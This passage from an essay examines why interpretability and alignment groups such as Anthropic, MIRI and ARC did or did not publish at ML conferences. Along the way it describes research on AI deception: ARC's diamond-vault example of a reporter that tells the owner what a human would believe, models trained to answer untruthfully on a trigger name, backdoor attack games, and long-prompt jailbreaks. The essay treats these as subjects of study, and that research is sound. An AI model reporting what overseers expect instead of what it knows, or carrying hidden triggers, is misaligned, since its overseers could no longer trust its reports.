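The two ICLR papers fit the idea that careers decide where researchers publish. Nanda was working independently, and the Redwood paper's first three authors were near the start of their research careers. Steinhardt was the last author of both papers and supervised doctoral students who needed publications. Anthropic's staff, who already had the jobs that many newcomers wanted, kept publishing on their own site. But these groups were working on different projects. A method that several groups developed at nearly the same time allows a closer comparison.

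That method is the sparse autoencoder. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of simpler features. In its basic form, training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*f*ᵢ|

Here *x* is the model's activity, *x̂* is the reconstruction, and each *f*ᵢ is the strength of one feature. The first part penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many features at once. Ideally, each remaining feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge.

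| First author | Working at the time with | First version | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | MATS and EleutherAI, an open research group | September 2023 | ICLR 2024 |
| Trenton Bricken | Anthropic | October 2023 | Transformer Circuits Thread |
| Senthooran Rajamanoharan | Google DeepMind | April 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 |
| Adly Templeton | Anthropic | May 2024 | Transformer Circuits Thread |
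| Leo Gao | OpenAI | June 2024 | ICLR 2025 |

The most closely matched papers are Cunningham's and Bricken's, which applied essentially the same idea to small language models and came out within weeks of each other. Cunningham's team, who were newcomers, submitted their paper to ICLR, while Bricken's team at Anthropic did not submit theirs to a conference. Cunningham later joined Anthropic. Career incentives explain this difference well, since newcomers can use an acceptance to show employers their research ability, and Anthropic's researchers could already point to their jobs.

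Rajamanoharan at DeepMind and Gao at OpenAI also worked for leading companies and were improving the same method as Anthropic's researchers, but they published at conferences. Working for a leading company or on this method therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic's papers stayed out. Commercial secrecy doesn't explain it either, because Anthropic put the papers online, where even its rivals could read them.

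Anthropic has no general objection to conferences either. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues there presented a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, at ICLR in 2024. That December, Cem Anil and colleagues presented work at NeurIPS on bypassing a model's safeguards with very long prompts. Several Anthropic researchers had also helped with the debate experiments that ICML accepted. Anthropic's interpretability team was the exception, most likely because of its history. Olah had spent years building an alternative to academic publishing and had concluded that even a journal was too restrictive. His colleagues had secure jobs and so risked little by following him, but people in similar jobs elsewhere kept submitting to conferences.

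Nanda's case also tests the career explanation, because he no longer needed acceptances once he joined DeepMind after the grokking paper. Despite his doubts about peer review, he has kept co-authoring conference papers, many of them led by MATS fellows. Like Stuart Russell at CHAI, he can take part to help his junior colleagues. That doesn't explain Rajamanoharan's paper, which Nanda wrote with other DeepMind staff. Habit or the wish for a wider audience seems a better explanation there.

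### Readers as reviewers

Research published on a website is criticized only by people who volunteer to do it. In July 2026 Anthropic's team posted an article arguing that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of much more automatic processing, according to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a copy of the site's feed. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a forum post, split the argument into four claims and judged each separately. It also reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, which is more work than most conference reviewers would do.

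Distill's editors had predicted something like this. They had noticed that reviewers worked much harder on papers they thought mattered to the community. But when reviewing is voluntary, authors who are already famous get most of the attention. An unknown researcher who posts a 60-page article may get no expert comments, whereas a conference assigns reviewers to every submission that meets its rules. Newcomers therefore have a reason to submit even if they only want to improve their work.

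Established researchers can also get formal review without the conferences' deadlines and page limits. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long review by researchers from universities, nonprofits and companies, appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, a peer-reviewed journal that takes submissions all year. Its many authors included senior professors who had little to gain from one more publication, so career advancement is a weak explanation for publishing there.

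Workshops are another compromise. The Redwood paper appeared at one during NeurIPS in 2022, before its ICLR presentation. ICML hosted a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024 and NeurIPS hosted another in 2025. Nanda and Chan helped organise both. Organisers of a dedicated workshop can find reviewers who know the subject, which was difficult when ICLR received the grokking and Redwood papers, and participants can discuss early results without waiting for the main track. Workshops also give students another place to submit, so career pressure and a wish to discuss research could each explain their growth.

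The organisers also included academics who were already publishing at the conferences. One of them, Atticus Geiger, had presented a method at NeurIPS in 2021 for matching a network's internal parts to an explanation of its behaviour, two years before mechanistic interpretability supposedly arrived at ICLR. Many other academics had studied the insides of language models without using the term. *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, a forum post, drew attention to how much of this literature safety researchers had overlooked, and one commenter thought they had probably repeated existing work as a result. Some of the interpretability papers that the three conferences have accepted since 2019 came from researchers who had moved from the forums or Anthropic's site, but many came from people who had been submitting to conferences all along.

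## MIRI and the Alignment Research Center, which mostly stayed away

In 2018, MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private, unlike Anthropic's interpretability team, which skips conferences but puts its results online. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, published its first major work as a long online document instead of a conference paper.

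Neither group awarded degrees or sold products, and their leaders had reputations among donors that did not depend on publishing another paper. Much of their work was also theoretical. All four pressures to publish at conferences were therefore fairly weak.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing by default

In November 2018, Soares announced in *2018 Update* (2018) that MIRI's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results private unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular benefit to safety. MIRI had been moving in this direction since early 2017, according to its *2017 in review* (2018).

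Soares said MIRI's aim was "deconfusion", which means reaching the point where people can think about a subject without talking nonsense. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks, hundreds of pages of observations on electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for Maxwell's equations. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders would also take time, and MIRI thought dangerous AI might arrive soon.

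Soares also worried that a theory of how to make AI safe could help people make it more powerful. Some discoveries carry little risk of this. Interval arithmetic, for example, calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, which makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster. But probability theory was central to the invention of modern machine learning. Soares didn't think MIRI could tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make.

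The same worry also hindered the research. MIRI's staff reported that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Under the new policy, they could have an idea before deciding whether to share it.

Soares complained in a footnote that AI had no venue for a paper whose main result was that its authors were less confused than before. Such results tend to sound obvious once stated. He apologised that his own papers for academics had explained badly what had confused him. MIRI would therefore have had trouble at machine learning conferences even without the policy. In 2017 its researchers had presented papers at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge, at a workshop on formal epistemology and at a conference on AI ethics. Reviewers at these venues were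 more used to this kind of work.

Soares expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, get advice from outsiders and raise money, since donors would see less of its work. He said MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier because of these drawbacks, and that it had become workable partly because money was less of a constraint. This is unusually direct evidence that the need for funding can lead a research group to publish, although MIRI might not have chosen conferences for the work it would have published.

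### What MIRI withheld and whom it hired

MIRI described its new research only in outline. The most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors. MIRI hoped to find a foundation for AI that people could understand and direct from the start. It was also trying to make parts of an AI's thinking transparent, and running experiments on alignment problems it considered deeper than the ones other researchers had implemented in software.

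This work involved more programming than the theory MIRI had published before, so MIRI didn't keep it private for lack of anything to test. But the experiments would not have impressed machine learning reviewers. Soares wrote that the new methods would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, and that the case for their importance still rested mostly on abstract arguments.

MIRI wanted programmers good enough for a senior job at Google, but didn't require a PhD, a background in machine learning or any research experience. It got to know candidates through internships, summer programmes and four-and-a-half-day workshops. Once they joined, they could tell whether a program passed its automatic checks or a proof worked, but senior colleagues judged whether the result mattered by their own ideas of what counted as progress. These colleagues would have learned little from a conference paper.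 A paper might have helped researchers who later left, because without one they had less to show another employer.

The policy had exceptions. When Evan Hubinger joined in 2019, he and MIRI agreed that his research would remain public by default. He explained in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he wanted to collaborate with both the safety and machine learning communities. Even so, most of the work he listed for 2020 was posts on the Alignment Forum. Other MIRI researchers' public work that year also appeared there, apart from an article in the *Journal of Applied Logics*, so permission to publish was evidently not enough to bring them to machine learning conferences.

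### The donors who made secrecy affordable

MIRI raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total, and about 42% of it came in cryptocurrency. The largest of these gifts were $1.01 million from an anonymous investor and about $765,000 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. MIRI spent just under $2.1 million that year, so it had enough money to keep operating even if it disappointed some donors.

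Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest institutional donor, more than tripled its support after MIRI announced that it would publish less. It gave $1.4 million in 2018 and about $2.3 million in 2019, MIRI (2019) reported, and an average of $4.38 million a year for 2020 and 2021, roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget. By then a committee of Open Philanthropy's staff and outside advisers set the size of the grants by averaging their votes. Open Philanthropy chose members who knew the recipient organisations well, so they could judge MIRI by more than its publication list. The increase suggests that alignment's biggest funder did not insist on papers.

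In 2021 an anonymous investor gave MIRI tokens that it sold for $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin gave another $4.4 million. Under the investor's terms, MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of the $15.6 million a year until 2024, and the rest from 2025.

### A failed project and a change of purpose

By December 2020 Soares thought the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). He did not know whether it had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the theory was wrong. Progress had also been too slow for a group that believed it was working to a deadline. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new projects.

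Peer review might have exposed a flaw earlier, or reviewers might have dismissed the whole approach without understanding it. Because MIRI kept the details private, outsiders can't tell which, and other researchers can't learn much from the failure. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, speaking personally, said that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee also considered the agent foundations team a clear success, because its ideas had become basic to wider discussions of agency. Much of that team's work was public, though it appeared more often on forums than in conference proceedings.

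MIRI then lost confidence in technical alignment research as a whole. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. He was somewhat more hopeful about politics because, after the release of ChatGPT, the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI made policy and communication its priorities and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

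One colleague argued in a dissenting footnote that MIRI's strength was research and that it should try to build an academic consensus on the risks. A reader asked how MIRI could hope to persuade a broad audience through LessWrong posts instead of journal articles. Another commenter answered that academic publishing was ten to a hundred times slower than writing for the media, and that forum posts reached decision-makers surprisingly often.

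The change left some of MIRI's theorists looking for support. According to comments on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, a new network applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several former MIRI researchers but received relatively little. They still had no institution and seemed likely to apply for money individually. Researchers in that position have more reason than MIRI's staff had to produce work that strangers can judge.

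MIRI (2025) described a communications team of about seven people, a governance team and a small amount of remaining technical alignment research. That year Soares and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's main donors, gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

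MIRI has since had papers at a machine learning conference. Its *Summary* (2026) describes six by its governance team at an ICML workshop in Seoul in July 2026. One tests whether developers could avoid limits on computing power by training a model across many small sites, and finds that they could exceed the highest current legal threshold with less than $4 billion of hardware. Another, which won a best paper award, shows how inspectors could check what a data centre is running by reproducing an AI's outputs exactly.

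These papers are about governance, not alignment, but their timing fits the persuasion motive well. In 2018 Soares stressed that MIRI's alignment research was not a form of outreach. Once MIRI's main aim became influencing people, it had a reason to go where AI researchers meet.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC published "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" in December 2021. In it, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu asked how people could get an AI to report what it knows when they can't check the answer themselves.

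Their main example is a vault containing a diamond. An AI operates the locks and machinery through plans too complicated for the owner to follow. Before the AI acts, a neural network called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show afterwards, and the owner approves plans that seem to leave the diamond in place. If a thief will take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the forecast footage will look fine. But the predictor may still represent the theft internally, because it must account for the thief to forecast the footage correctly.

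The owner could train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" The training examples have to be cases where the owner knows the answer. The resulting reporter might translate the information in the predictor's internal activity, or it might work out what a person watching the footage would believe and give that answer instead.

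| What happens | Translating reporter | Reporter that imitates a person |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in the vault | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | No | Yes |

The two reporters disagree only in the last case, which the owner can't label correctly. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an explanation for general readers, points out that perfect training answers don't solve the problem, because they give an AI no reason to prefer telling the truth to saying what people think is true.

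ARC looked for solutions by having one person propose a training method and another describe a situation in which it would fail. For example, one proposal was to favour simple reporters, in the hope that translating what the predictor knows is simpler than imitating a person. The objection was that translation might be more complicated if the predictor represents the world very differently from the way people do. ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so it rejected any method with even one plausible failure.

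ARC described its main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seemed hard and important. This was difficult to turn into a nine-page conference paper, because the report had no solution to compare with a baseline and its value lay largely in its long series of failed proposals.

ARC got outside criticism by offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new proposals. In an early round, ARC assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. It also published counterexamples to approaches others had suggested. By the end of the contest, it had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. A conference would have given ARC a few reviewers, who might have spent their time considering whether the report belonged there. The prize attracted many people willing to work on the problem itself, but running it took a lot of money and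 staff time.

### A related question becomes an experiment

University researchers brought a closely related question to ICLR in 2023. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues asked whether a language model's knowledge could be found from its internal activity, without using its answers or any human labels. Avoiding labels matters because a method trained on people's answers might learn to imitate people.

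Burns and colleagues used the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model one version with the answer "Yes" and another with "No". A small program called a probe then turned the model's internal activity for each version into a probability that the version was true. If *p*₁ is the probability for "Yes" and *p*₂ is the probability for "No", training minimises

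(*p*₁ − (1 − *p*₂))² + min(*p*₁, *p*₂)²

The first part is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part rewards confidence. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the second part, a probe that answered 0.5 to everything would have a loss of zero instead of 0.25.

The probe could also learn the shortcut of calling every "Yes" version true. To make this harder, Burns and colleagues first subtracted the average activity for "Yes" versions from the activity for each "Yes" version, and did the same for the "No" versions. The method still sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true, so they scored it using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

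The probe was about 71% accurate across six models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67% for the models' own answers. It also remained accurate when a misleading prompt made a model answer wrongly. The gain was modest, but the paper had a baseline for comparison, which ARC's report lacked.

The experiment did not settle ARC's question, because Burns and colleagues tested the probe on questions that people could already answer. The difficulty in the diamond example arises when nobody can answer the question. In a separate forum post, which had more room for the argument, Burns explained how the method might contribute to alignment.

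Several of the criticisms concerned whether the probe had found knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that any property that some questions have and others lack, such as mentioning a river, can satisfy the training formula equally well. A probe that gives 1 and 0 for questions that mention a river, and 0 and 1 for the rest, has a loss of zero but does not detect truth. In the paper's experiments, when the researchers added irrelevant words to the text, the probe sometimes learned to detect those words.

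On the Alignment Forum, Scott Emmons argued that most of the method's accuracy came from the pairs of opposite statements, because simpler methods applied to the same pairs were nearly as accurate. The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes could fail on sentences changed only by adding the word "not". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) modifies the method by grouping similar examples and removing each group's average, so that distracting features have less influence. This helps the probe find the intended answer, but can't distinguish a model's knowledge from its representation of somebody else's beliefs.

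The research group EleutherAI also took up ARC's problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), researchers trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the text. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in a standard accuracy measure between the models' truthful and untruthful answers, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. The task was easier than the one in the vault because the researchers knew the right answers and used some of them in training, but it came closer to a case in which a model says one thing and represents another.

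### When ARC's own work reached reviewers

In 2022 ARC went beyond online reports and released a long preprint, "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence", about how to make reasonable estimates without a proof. Mathematicians estimate how often *n* and *n* + 2 are both prime, for instance, by first treating the two events as independent and then correcting for known connections between them. ARC wanted a general method for making such estimates, which it hoped to apply to neural networks. The preprint again mainly presented an open problem.

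Two later papers had more conventional results. "Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" appeared in 2025 at Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science, a peer-reviewed conference. It describes a game in which an attacker changes a program's behaviour on one secret input, and a defender must recognise that input when it arrives. ARC proved that if the defender has unlimited computing power, whether it can win depends on essentially the same measure of complexity that determines whether a program can be learned from examples. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the attacker can hide the change in some programs from any defender with realistic computing power.

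The other paper, "Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models", appeared at ICLR in 2025. If a model produces a dangerous output once in a billion tries, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate such probabilities in small language models. Two approaches beat random testing, and the better one searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely, then corrected for the bias this search introduced. The other extrapolated from the model's internal activity.

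Comparing ARC's own publications is more informative than comparing ARC with a university group, because ARC's funding and research aims changed less than the form of its results. ARC released open problems as reports and preprints, and published a set of theorems at a theory conference and an experiment at ICLR. Theory can therefore pass peer review when it is presented as theorems, though a theory conference may suit it better than NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Staff changes might also have influenced where ARC published. Hilton had worked at OpenAI, where he co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and Wu was starting a research career.

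MIRI's absence is harder to interpret because MIRI is a single organisation that had several possible reasons to stay away from conferences. Its researchers had patient donors, doubted that reviewers would understand their work, feared helping others to build dangerous AI and thought they had little time. Any one of these might have been enough. Secrecy did not apply in Hubinger's case but the other reasons did, and he still published mostly on the forum while at MIRI. The study of deceptive language models that he later led at Anthropic was also a preprint.
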